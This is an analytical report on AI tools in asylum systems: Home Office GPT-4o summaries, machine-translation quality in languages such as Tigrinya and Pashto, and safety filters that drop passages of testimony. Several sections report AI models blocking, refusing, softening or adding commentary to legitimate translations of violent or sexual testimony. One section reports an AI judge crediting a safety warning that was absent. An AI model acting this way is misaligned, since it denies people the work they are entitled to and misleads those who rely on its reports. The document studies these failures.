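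Some of the 45 summaries may have been accurate but unhelpful, and some of the 139 may have left out something important, so 22% is not the share of summaries that contain an error. The rate also depends on the counting method.

| How to count | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, all summaries checked | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| First review, leaving out the 19 with no stated result | 45 of 184 | 24% |
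| First review, if all 19 also failed | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Second review, as a share of all summaries checked | 30 of 203 | 15% |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners as saying that both the 22% and the 15% are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. However, the specialists in the pilot removed summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete, while the later reviewers used a different test, so the higher figures may mean that the tool got worse or that the reviewers were stricter. Open Rights Group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear.

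How the Home Office chose the 203 matters even more, and it has not published its method. The campaigners call it dip sampling, which usually means spot-checking some cases. If the choice was random, sampling error would put the first-review failure rate between about 17% and 28%. If staff picked cases that looked difficult, the observed rate is too high for the tool as a whole, and if they picked short or simple interviews, it is too low.

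Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of the summaries it generated. That estimate assumes one summary for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the Home Office handled in four months, though the tool came into use only at the end of the first month. The true share could be several times larger.

A random sample of 203 would be nearly as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000, but it is too small to break down by language. If five of the 203 interviews were in Tigrinya, that would be too few to show whether summaries of Tigrinya interviews fail more often. The Home Office would need to know this because weak interpreting in a language produces confusing transcripts, which are probably harder to summarise.

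All these figures concern only the summary, not the interpreting. If an interpreter wrongly says "cousin", the English transcript will have "cousin" too, and a reviewer who compares the summary with the transcript won't catch the mistake. Any interpreting errors are therefore in addition to the 22%.

### What applicants learn, and who checks

Asylum seekers in Britain receive the transcript and can send corrections, but they don't receive the summary. In *Asylum* (2026), Norris told Parliament that claimants get no details of the processes or tools used on their cases and that AI had not changed this. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used", Illingworth reports.

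This secrecy excludes the applicant, the person most likely to notice a mistake. Alsherif and Deen (2026) make the same complaint in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, and say the tools could be unlawful. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 gives more detailed reasons. According to EIN, it warns that inaccurate summaries could lead to decisions based on "material errors of fact", and argues that fairness requires officials to tell applicants about the AI and show them its output. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a ruling, and the Home Office could answer that officials take many notes that applicants never see. But officials who write notes have usually read the interview, whereas a GPT-4o summary may be the first version of the applicant's account that an official reads.

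The campaigners also found little checking beyond the 203 summaries. Ministers told them that a quality check examines whether officials have considered all the evidence, but it doesn't assess the summaries. Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 15% of thousands of summaries were faulty, officials either missed most of the faults or noticed them and didn't report them.

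The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the instructions that determine what GPT-4o includes. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department was entitled to withhold material on its evaluation of the AI pilots, partly because the material concerned policy still in development. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has said that it is completing the records retrospectively and plans no independent audit while the tools are at an early stage.

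The borders inspectorate may still inspect the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspectorate would not confirm what it is considering, but it had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool varied.

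### The Home Office's case

The department's main argument is that the tool does not decide claims. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, so they should still find in the transcript any fact missing from the summary. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and an official may return to one weeks after the interview. A one-page outline of the story is a useful reminder, and most pilot survey respondents wanted to keep it.

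Illingworth sees a contradiction here, because the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is partly right, but people also read faster when they already know the outline, and the users who called the summary a refresher were describing something of this kind. Still, a third is a large cut in reading time, and nobody measured how much of it came from skimming or skipping pages. No one interviewed in the pilot thought the summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and only 11 users of the tool gave interviews.

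Officials working without AI also often make mistakes. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that only 52% of British asylum decisions checked internally by the Home Office for 2024 met its standards. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, later noted significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions. Officials who struggle with long transcripts already miss details, and a good summary might help them miss fewer. The pilot found no such improvement, but it was small, and a better model that cited the transcript might help more.

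Open Rights Group also doubts the savings. By its analysis, monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing, the mix of cases and policy changes could all explain this, so it is not evidence that the tool slows officials down. But any minutes saved per transcript haven't yet led to faster decisions overall.

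Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. A narrower remedy would deal with much of the problem. Each summary could give the question number for every fact, so that an official could check it in seconds, and the applicant's lawyer could receive the summary with the transcript. The department has told reporters that it will publish updated evaluations. For one of them, bilingual reviewers could trace each important fact in a random sample of summaries back through the transcript to the audio. This would show how many mistakes began with the interpreter and how many with GPT-4o.

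## Tests of AI translation in the languages of people seeking asylum

The Home Office checked 203 summaries, too few to show whether its software performs worse on interviews in some languages than in others. Outside researchers have tested AI in several languages that asylum seekers speak, including Tigrinya, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Their three main studies used notices for residents of reception centres, public health texts and chatbot answers, rather than asylum seekers' accounts of what happened to them.

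### Notices in Belgian reception centres

Staff in Belgian reception centres often have to tell residents about an appointment, a house rule or a transport problem in languages the staff don't speak. A team at Ghent University built a tool for this with Fedasil, the federal agency responsible for the centres. Staff write a message in Dutch, French or English, and the tool translates it into the residents' languages and sends it by WhatsApp. *MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that began in seven centres in autumn 2025.

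The tool uses ModernMT, an adaptive form of NMT. Besides its general training, an adaptive system draws on a translation memory, a store of earlier sentences with approved translations. When a new sentence resembles a stored one, the system adjusts its output towards the approved wording.

Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, tested whether LLMs could do better with the same kind of help. They used texts from asylum reception, 14 target languages and a translation memory of only 358 sentences. To give an LLM the benefit of the memory, they used fuzzy-match prompting ("fuzzy match" is translators' jargon for a stored sentence that is similar to the new one but not identical). *Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of the technique with GPT-3.5, found the matches by comparing meanings. In outline,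 the method works like this:

1. The program turns each stored sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It does the same with the new sentence and measures how close it is to each stored one. A common measure is the cosine, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
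3. It selects the closest few sentences and puts them into the prompt with their approved translations.
4. It adds the new sentence and asks the LLM to translate it.

Suppose the new message is "The doctor will not come on Thursday", and the memory contains "The doctor will come on Tuesday" with a good Tigrinya translation. The LLM can copy most of the Tigrinya sentence and only has to translate the "not" and the day itself. In one set of results from the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 scored 36.4 on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words, when given one match, 39.8 with three and 41.8 with seven. Most of that gain came by the third match.

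A translation memory of 358 sentences will contain no close match for many messages. In the study by Moerman and her co-authors, adaptive NMT performed best overall, but Gemini Pro performed best in six of the 14 languages. De Wilde and colleagues call the results for LLMs variable. An agency that serves many language groups should therefore choose software separately for each language, even if that means paying for two systems.

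The technique is riskier for testimony than for notices. If the translation memory contains "The soldiers shot my brother" from an earlier case and a new applicant says "The soldiers shot my cousin", the LLM may copy "brother" into the new translation. A list of approved terms for military ranks, places and relatives would provide much of the benefit without showing the model one person's story while it translates another's.

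The Ghent team also had 28 language experts assess ModernMT's translations of 90 messages into all 14 languages in May and June 2025. The Tigrinya, Somali and Persian translations were weak. In March 2026, one expert in each of five languages assessed translations of 40 messages that staff had actually sent. The Arabic, Persian and Somali translations were acceptable but sometimes took effort to understand. The Pashto was too formal and far from how people speak. The Tigrinya often lost the core meaning, and the team judged it too poor to use.

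Only one expert assessed each language, and some experts may have been stricter than others. But strictness can't explain translations that lost the core meaning, and Tigrinya did badly in both rounds. It was also among the six languages that staff used most. Staff reported that most residents found the system clear, but this doesn't show that the translations were good. Tigrinya speakers may have been a small part of that group, or residents may have been reluctant to complain to the people who run their accommodation.

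### Tigrinya into English

These tests all concern translation into the residents' languages, but testimony mostly has to be translated out of them. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested both directions for 30 languages. They used TICO-19, a public collection of COVID-19 texts that people had translated from English, with about 2,000 test sentences per language. They compared four models that anyone can download: the translation models NLLB-200 and X-ALMA, and the general LLMs Aya-101 and Llama 3.2.

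Software usually did better when translating into English, which is encouraging for testimony. However, some of the published scores look wrong. For NLLB-200's translations from English into French, Russian, Urdu and Indonesian, the paper lists identical scores under two different metrics, which would almost never agree to two decimal places. It also lists an NLLB-200 score of only 5.6 for Latin American Spanish, which is easy for software, but 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde, which is hard. The researchers may have mixed up some rows. Aya-101's scores look more plausible, and they show a large difference between translating into English and out of it.

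| Language | Aya-101, from English | Aya-101, into English |
|---|---|---|
| Sorani Kurdish | 2.0 | 27.9 |
| Tigrinya | 4.7 | 26.7 |
| Somali | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Amharic | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Dari | 17.4 | 34.4 |
| Southern Pashto | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| Arabic | 24.9 | 36.0 |
| Western Persian | 27.4 | 35.8 |
| Latin American Spanish | 46.8 | 48.6 |

These are spBLEU scores. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a translation below 20 has lost a lot of information, one between 20 and 29 conveys part of the meaning with major errors, and one above 35 is generally understandable. The scores in the right-hand column are easier to compare with each other, because Aya-101's translations were all scored against the same English sentences. They probably overstate how well the software would translate testimony, such as a Tigrinya speaker's description of her arrest, because its input was a careful written translation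 of edited English.

All four models are also old. The newest dates from early 2025 at the latest, and the Llama 3.2 version tested was the smallest available. The newest models in *Hy-MT3* have high average scores, but these are on a different scale, so they don't show how much Tigrinya translation has improved. The averages could also easily include poor results for a few languages. The crisis study doesn't cover Rohingya or Haitian Creole, which many refugees speak.

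### Translations that change the urgency

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also argue that a translation can look adequate and still make an emergency seem less urgent. They used ChatGPT to write short disaster scenarios, chose 100, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200. Llama 3.2 then rated the urgency of each version on a six-point scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". It rated a major gas leak as "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic.

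Such ratings are weak evidence about the translations, because the small Llama model could hardly read some of these languages. It scored 1.4 when translating from Amharic into English. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a usable rating to at least 80% of the scenarios.

The translations printed in the paper are better evidence. One English message warns of strong winds and asks for help securing loose objects and trimming trees. The Marathi and Amharic versions contain only the warning. The Marathi is a complete, sensible sentence, so anyone who read it alone would have no reason to suspect that a request was missing. Another message says that rivers are rising and tells people to open community shelters. The Spanish version describes shelters being opened instead of telling people to open them, although nearly every word is translated correctly. A similar error in an asylum statement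 could turn a threat into a report of something already over, or an order to leave into a decision to leave.

According to the paper, people rate urgency consistently in different languages, but the published data don't clearly support this. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi took part, and each rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in translation. In the set of ratings the paper draws on for its example of human judgement, none of the scenarios rated Critical in English kept that rating in translation, and 29% became Not Urgent. Different people rated the English and translated versions of each scenario, so some of this may just be disagreement between raters. The study makes a good case that translation can change how urgent a message seems, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

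### Chatbot answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI on human rights, worked with Respond's linguists to test how AI models answer questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask, for example about healthcare, enrolling a child in school or the asylum process. Experts wrote 120 prompts, which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains 655 comparisons between the English answers and those in the other languages. The linguists rated the answers in both languages for factual accuracy, practical usefulness, tone and empathy, fairness, safety and privacy, and whether the model withheld information.

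Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that every model did worse in other languages than in English, most of all in Sorani and Pashto. One linguist found some of the Kurdish complete nonsense. Other answers were readable but dangerous. A Farsi answer about a political refugee recommended contacting the Iranian embassy. In another scenario, an undocumented person who couldn't see a doctor described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies, but in English Gemini sometimes declined to list any and urged the person to get medical help.

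The test rated answers rather than translations. A bad answer in Sorani may come from poor Sorani, ignorance of asylum law or poor judgement, and the overall rating doesn't separate them. A model that translates testimony has to read Sorani and write English, and it may do both much better than it writes Sorani. Newer models have also replaced all three models tested. OpenAI's current generation is GPT-6 and Google's is Gemini 4.

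Still, the results are relevant to anyone choosing software for testimony. A model that responds cautiously in English may not do so in Pashto, so testing a tool only in English can miss a serious fault. The study also compared the linguists' ratings with those of an AI judge, which researchers now use to score translations too.

### The AI judge and the linguists

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded its own answers as well as those of its competitors. It flagged differences in tone and empathy between the two languages in 159 cases, while the linguists flagged them in 241, so it missed at least 82 of the cases they found. The linguists often answered "unsure" when asked whether a response was fair, but the judge never did. In several cases it credited a model with a safety warning that wasn't in the answer.

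Tone is partly a matter of taste, and Respond campaigns for human translators, so its linguists may have been quicker to find fault. An invented safety warning is more clearly an error. Neither the linguists' ratings nor the judge's are a reliable guide to factual accuracy because, as Taraaz notes, the linguists could search the web but didn't always check names and laws, and the judge couldn't search at all. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The licence forbids large AI companies to train on the linguists' ratings, which protects the linguists' work but also prevents those companies from using it to improve their systems' Pashto.

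Roya Pakzad, who founded Taraaz, followed this up with the software company Mozilla.ai in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They gave the same three chatbots 30 asylum questions, each in English and Farsi. One author, who is fluent in Farsi, and an automated judge called FlowJudge each rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed a written safety policy.

| Chatbot | Language | Human rating | FlowJudge, with the policy in English |
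|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 4.53 | 4.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | English | 3.93 | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o | Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | English | 4.10 | 4.20 |
| Mistral Small | Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 |

The human evaluator rated the Farsi answers lower than the English ones for all three chatbots, but FlowJudge rated them higher for two of the three. Anyone relying on FlowJudge to decide whether Mistral Small was ready for Farsi speakers would have concluded that it worked better in Farsi than in English.

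Another judge, Glider, was stricter than the human but very inconsistent. When the researchers replaced the English policy with an equivalent Farsi version, its score changed by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. It also criticised one answer for misdescribing people the answer never mentioned, and in another case treated the user as Syrian without basis.

The exact gaps don't mean much because there was only one human rater, and larger and newer judges would probably do better. But the pattern still matters for translation. A judge that is worse at Farsi than English may miss errors in Farsi, so its scores can be too high in the languages where the software is weakest. The AI judge that Zouhar and colleagues used also scored GPT-5.6 Sol's translations too highly. An AI judge can help find passages that a person should check, but the passages it approves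 still need human review.

### The cost of keeping testimony in-house

The Belgian centres largely avoided the confidentiality problem. Staff are told in training and in the user manual never to put personal data in a message, and De Wilde and colleagues considered the privacy safeguards in the paid version of ModernMT sufficient for what remained. An asylum lawyer can't follow the same rule, because testimony consists largely of personal data. She could replace names with placeholders before sending the text to an outside company, but a village, a date and an unusual injury may still identify the applicant, and someone would have to put the names back afterwards.

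A safer option is to run a model on computers that the organisation controls. Ticona and Anastasopoulos write that humanitarian groups can use such a model without an internet connection, that outsiders can inspect it, and that the company that made it can't alter or withdraw it. Courts could therefore run the same version again if a dispute arose years later. But the organisation needs hardware and technical staff.

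In the crisis study, keeping translation in-house would also have meant accepting poor translations into Tigrinya and Sorani, where no downloadable model scored above 21. The loss in quality has probably shrunk a lot since, at least for clean written text, because DeepSeek's models, which can usually be downloaded, now compete with the best outside services. The largest models need equipment that an asylum authority could afford but a small charity couldn't.

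A sensible authority would compare the best model it can run itself with the best outside service for each language. If the outside service is only slightly better, the in-house model is the better choice for testimony. If the outside service is much better, as may still be the case for Tigrinya, the authority should pay for a human translator bound to secrecy, who offers both quality and confidentiality.

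### A test on asylum statements

None of these studies measures how often software changes a fact that could decide an asylum claim. The Afghan affidavit in which "I" became "we" shows that it happens, but nobody knows how many other affidavits went through the same kind of tool without harm. A test that answered the question could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect about 200 accounts in each language, with audio recordings and transcripts of the original words. Closed asylum cases would be the most realistic source, with the applicants' consent. Alternatively, refugees could tell invented stories in their own dialects, which would let the researchers publish examples.
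2. Before anyone translates the accounts, two people who know the language and asylum law list the facts that could matter: who did what to whom, when, where and why, and who else was there.
3. Current LLMs, a free phone app, a model that runs in-house and a professional translator each translate every account.
4. Bilingual reviewers, who don't know which translation is which, mark each fact as correct, changed or missing. They also look for added facts and for passages that the software left untranslated.
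5. Asylum officials compare each translation with the record of a separate interview with the same person and list the contradictions they find. The researchers count those that don't exist in the original language.

The main result should be the share of accounts with at least one wrong fact, since one can be enough for a refusal. That share can be high even if the software rarely makes mistakes. If it gets each fact wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, then an account with n facts contains at least one error with probability

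1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each file contains 40 facts and the software has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, about 33% of files would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so the true share would probably be lower, but it could still be a large minority of files.

Two hundred accounts would give a usable estimate of the rate of serious errors. If 10% of them contained a serious error, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish languages that the system translates safely from those it doesn't, but not to rank two good systems. If the reviewers found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

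The professional translator's results would be as valuable as the software's, because there is no reliable error rate for human translators either. The fifth step matters because many factual errors are harmless. An official may not care whether a witness stood beside a bridge or under it, but will care if the applicant was alone in one version and with her family in the other.

The reviewers could use an AI judge to flag suspicious passages, as long as they also checked a random sample of those it didn't flag. The researchers would have to keep most of the accounts private, so that companies couldn't train on them, and repeat the test when important new models came out. The new EU rule on recording asylum interviews should make the material easier to get.

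## Gemini and a prisoner's memoir: content filters that leave passages untranslated

Any test on asylum statements would have to check for missing passages, because some AI systems leave out violent or sexual text when translating. The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025), which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate an 18th-century memoir by Osman Agha, an Ottoman whom the Austrians held as a prisoner of war for 11 years. Gemini's content filter, a separate classifier that blocks text it scores as harmful, left 23% of the sentences untranslated.

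Newer models have replaced Gemini 1.5, and Google has changed how its filters work by default. But filters and refusals still exist, and there seems to be no comparable published test of a current model on a victim's own account.

### The Osman Agha experiment

In his memoir, finished in May 1724, Osman Agha describes his capture, his years in captivity, a relationship with an Austrian noblewoman and his escape in disguise. People in it beat, rob, rape and kill each other, as they do in many asylum statements, but the memoir is neither pornographic nor a call to violence. Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford, chose an old text partly because using a living survivor's testimony to test a company's model would raise problems of privacy and consent.

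The memoir is in Ottoman Turkish, which even native speakers of modern Turkish can't readily follow. Tekgürler used an edition in Latin letters and a program that matched its sentences with those of a published English translation, which produced 755 pairs. The test then went as follows:

1. Code adapted from one of Google's own examples sent Gemini each Ottoman sentence separately, asked for an English translation, and saved the answer with the filter's scores.
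2. Gemini left 208 sentences untranslated.
3. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so the code sent those 208 again with the same prompt. Gemini translated 34 of them.
4. The remaining 174 sentences, 23% of the total, stayed blocked.

Tekgürler repeated the procedure with a 1954 German translation of the memoir. Of 1,699 sentences, 363 failed on the first attempt and 327 (19%) were still blocked after the second. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the lower figure doesn't match these counts.

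The German test checks whether the filter blocked Ottoman sentences simply because it couldn't process a rare language. If so, nearly all of the German should have got through, because German is one of the languages with the most training data. The main cause was therefore probably what the memoir describes. The position of the blocked sentences also supports this. Blocks for sexual content clustered in the part about the noblewoman, while blocks for a mixture of hate speech, harassment and dangerous content were most common around the capture and the escape.

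The gap between 19% and 23% could come from sentence length rather than stricter filtering of Ottoman. The memoir has 1,095 sentences in the Ottoman edition and 2,101 in the German one, so an average Ottoman sentence covers about twice as much of the story and contains more that could trigger the filter.

### Probability, severity and four kinds of harm

Google's filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful in each of four categories, and how severe the harm would be. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, both scores run from 0 to 1, and the filter converts them into four levels, from negligible to high. It blocks the text if a score reaches the level the developer has set. According to an earlier Google page, the filter by default blocked any text with a medium or higher probability of harm in any one category.

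In one example from Tekgürler, the filter blocked a prompt that scored 0.77 for probability and 0.82 for severity in the sexual category, even though its other six scores were all below 0.5. Across all the blocked sentences, probability and severity scores were strongly correlated, with coefficients of 0.914 for Ottoman and 0.935 for German.

| Category | Google's definition, in short | Blocked Ottoman sentences (of 174) | Blocked German sentences (of 327) |
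|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Threats, bullying or abuse aimed at another person | 130 | 184 |
| Hate speech | Harmful comments about identity or protected attributes | 58 | 74 |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content | 50 | 138 |
| Dangerous content | Promoting or giving access to harmful goods and activities | 41 | 79 |

The columns add up to more than the totals because many sentences fell into several categories. Tekgürler calls the Ottoman and German patterns broadly similar, and harassment is the most common category in both. But the sexual category accounts for 42% of the German blocks and 29% of the Ottoman ones, so the language or the translator's wording seems to have affected which label a passage received.

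Google's definition of harassment doesn't fit most testimony. A man who describes how a guard beat him isn't threatening or abusing anyone. The violence in the sentence apparently triggered the filter, even though the speaker was reporting it.

### The forge, the accusation and the killings

Only one Ottoman sentence triggered all four categories. In it, a man beats Osman Agha and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop to be shackled, and then to jail. The filter gave the sentence a sexual severity score of 0.637, although nothing sexual happens in it. Tekgürler blames the word *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman but means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filter switched off, Gemini could work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence and correctly translated the word as "forge".

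In another blocked sentence, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. The filter gave it a sexual severity score of 0.867 and also flagged it as harassment and dangerous content. Tekgürler objects that sexual assault isn't sexually explicit content. A filter that treats the two as the same will tend to remove the allegations a court most needs to hear.

The filter also blocked a passage about Austrian soldiers robbing and murdering Muslims. Officers shot a few of the soldiers to stop them, but the others carried on. The severity scores were low, at 0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech, but the filter's confidence was above 60% in both categories. Both sides in a war crimes case could want this passage, because it is evidence that the soldiers committed murder and that their commanders tried to prevent it.

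Even with the adjustable filters switched off, Gemini 1.5 did not translate a sentence that combined sexual content with the age of 15. Tekgürler suspected a protection beyond those filters and wrote a simple test sentence in Turkish, in which a girl says that she is 15 and that someone sexually assaulted her. Gemini 1.5 did not translate that sentence either.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes a layer of protection against severe harms, including child exploitation, that customers can't disable. That layer probably explains why the passages were left untranslated. Google has good reasons for it, but in this case it blocked the victim's own account. At Akayesu's trial, software like this could have left out the first testimony about rape, which came from the mother of a six-year-old victim.

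### Use and mention

Linguists and philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who shouts "cockroach" at his neighbour uses the insult, while the neighbour mentions it when telling a court what the man shouted. Tekgürler cites research by Gligoric and colleagues, who found that language software has great difficulty telling the two apart.

Testimony contains many mentions because witnesses have to repeat threats, orders and insults, and the exact words can be evidence of a motive. A translator then reports what the witness reported. Tekgürler leaves open whether translation is strictly a form of mention but notes that the two have much in common.

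*Take the context into consideration before saying the content is prohibited*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, describes a user turning legislation into plain English when Gemini blocked a section about helping military investigators combat child sexual exploitation. Times Higher Education's *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI 'censorship'* describes an AI tool that flagged the word "genocide" on a poster for a genocide studies conference and suggested "G Studies" instead.

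The distinction doesn't justify translating everything. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous when quoted, because the harm comes from the information. An insult or an account of a killing does no comparable harm when a witness repeats it to a judge. A filter designed for translation could therefore be strict about such instructions and much more lenient about accounts of violence.

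### Blocks, refusals, softened wording and commentary

Filtering is one of several ways safety measures can damage a translation. The table shows four possible results for an invented sentence whose correct English translation is "They held me down and raped me."

| Failure | What the software returns |
|---|---|
| Blocked text | Nothing, or an error code |
| Refusal by the model | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
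| Softened wording | They held me down and hurt me. |
| Added commentary | They held me down and raped me. Survivors of sexual violence can find support through local helplines. |

A filter can block a prompt before the model produces anything. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives an example in which Microsoft's Azure service rejected a prompt with an error message, so OpenAI's o4-mini never answered it. A filter can also check the model's answer and delete it.

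*MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) reports blocked translations in a comparison of translation systems. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 translate 997 general sentences in all 20 directions between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. Out of nearly 20,000 translations each, GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty answers and PaLM-2 returned 23. The researchers read all the sentences that had come back empty and found that they concerned topics such as racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs and explosives.

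Results also differed by target language. An English sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the filter when the target was Czech. Either the filter checked the translation as well as the English, or it gave different results on different runs, as Tekgürler's second pass suggests it might. A court that works in English and French therefore has to test a tool in both. Google Translate, the conventional system in the comparison, skipped nothing and scored almost as well as the LLM versions available in March 2024.

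Refusals come from the model itself, because developers train it to decline certain requests. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) tested LLMs on labeling themes, not translating, in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, often because of graphic descriptions. They also often refused to discuss race and sexual activity, which were central to the interviews.

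Asking for a faithful translation can make refusals more common. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on translating collections of text posted online. Refusals rose to as much as 8% when the prompt included the guidelines for each collection, which told the model to preserve profanity. If a lawyer tells a similar model to keep every insult, it might refuse to translate some of the sentences that contain one.

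Softened wording is harder to notice than an untranslated passage because it looks like an ordinary translation. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, says that LLMs sometimes rewrote Kremlin statements to praise Ukraine's government and condemn Putin. A model that did this to a commander's speech could remove the evidence of his intent.

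Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports on a study in which Jan Burzlaff had ChatGPT retell interviews that Holocaust survivors gave in 1995. ChatGPT left out some of the most harrowing details. This is only weak evidence about translation, because a retelling has to leave something out.

GDELT also found that an LLM can add commentary to a translation. In its example, a Russian official says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, and the LLM adds a sentence calling this false, without marking it as a note. In a witness statement, such an addition would look like the witness's own words, unlike the leftover ChatGPT offer in YR's letter.

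A second post, GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, says that LLMs refused to translate news about Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues, LGBTQ+ people and discrimination far more often than other news. If this is still true, it is especially bad for asylum seekers, who usually have to show that they were persecuted because of their religion, ethnicity, politics or membership of a social group. The examples in the posts seem to come from Joe Biden's presidency. Because the posts give no dates, counts or model names, they are useful for identifying possible failures but not for estimating how often they happen.

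### Two sentences missing from a statement of 400

Suppose that a woman's written statement has 400 sentences. Her lawyer's program sends them to an LLM one at a time, skips any that return an error and joins up the rest. This is an invented extract, correctly translated:

> 211. On the second night, two soldiers came into the cell.
> 212. They held me down and raped me.
> 213. One of them said that my people were dogs.
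> 214. In the morning, a guard brought bread.

If the filter blocks sentences 212 and 213, the lawyer receives this:

> On the second night, two soldiers came into the cell. In the morning, a guard brought bread.

The English translation is fluent, the story makes sense, and 99.5% of the sentences are there, but it omits the rape and the best evidence of the soldiers' motive. When the woman describes the rape at her interview, the official may suspect that she invented it to strengthen her claim, because it isn't in the English file.

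Tekgürler argues that translation mistakes stand out, while refusals can go unnoticed when the code moves on to the next sentence. Mistakes don't always stand out, as the "we" in the Afghan woman's affidavit shows, but a reader can at least question a wrong word. An official who reads "my cousin" may ask which cousin, but he has no reason to ask about a sentence he doesn't know exists.

A low rate of blocking can be more dangerous than a high one because the gaps are easier to miss. At the 23% rate that Tekgürler found, a 400-sentence statement would lose about 92 sentences, and the lawyer would probably notice. At GPT-3.5's rate in the Slavic test, it would lose about two. PaLM-2 blocked only about 0.12% of its translations, but even at that rate, the formula for wrong facts in an asylum file gives the statement a 38% chance of losing at least one sentence. Blocks cluster in violent passages,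 so fewer statements would be affected than the formula predicts, but each of those would lose more. Testimony also contains far more violence than the general text in the Slavic test, which would raise the rate.

Sending the whole statement at once makes a block obvious, because it stops the entire translation. But a model translating a long document may drop or shorten a paragraph without returning an error code. Tekgürler notes that a few untranslated sentences also become easier to overlook as inputs get longer.

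### The case for filters

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that LLMs translate too much. It notes that an international translators' association requires its members, under its code, to refuse material that could harm the public interest. It also mentions Mehanna, whose conviction for supporting Al Qaeda covered his translations of extremist books and videos.

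Chu and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,357 harmful passages written by another model and asked for translations, summaries and seven other kinds of text. On average, 51% of the translation requests produced output that an automated classifier rated harmful, compared with 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. They treat these outputs as safety failures, but an investigator who needs to read a militia's orders would want the translation.

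The other 39% for Gemini 3 Pro may include complete translations that the classifier failed to recognise as harmful, as well as refusals and softened translations, so it isn't a refusal rate. The results by subject are more useful. Across the nine kinds of task, a graphically violent passage led to 4.8 harmful answers on average, and a hateful one to only 0.9. The models may therefore be more likely to reproduce violent passages than hateful ones. If so, a translation could keep a witness's account of the blows but lose the insults that explain them.

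The argument for filters is strongest for child abuse material and weapons instructions. OpenAI bans any use of its services to exploit or sexualise children, and a company usually can't tell whether the person who pastes in a text is a survivor, a lawyer or an abuser. Someone who wanted a bomb manual translated could claim it was evidence. The argument is much weaker for ordinary accounts of violence, because the user already has the text and conventional translation software will usually translate it.

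Developers of translation systems used to have a simpler rule. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's paper on its translation model for 200 languages, says that a reliable system should be able to translate any content, including offensive language, without adding any of its own. Courts require similar completeness from interpreters.

### What Google and OpenAI now allow

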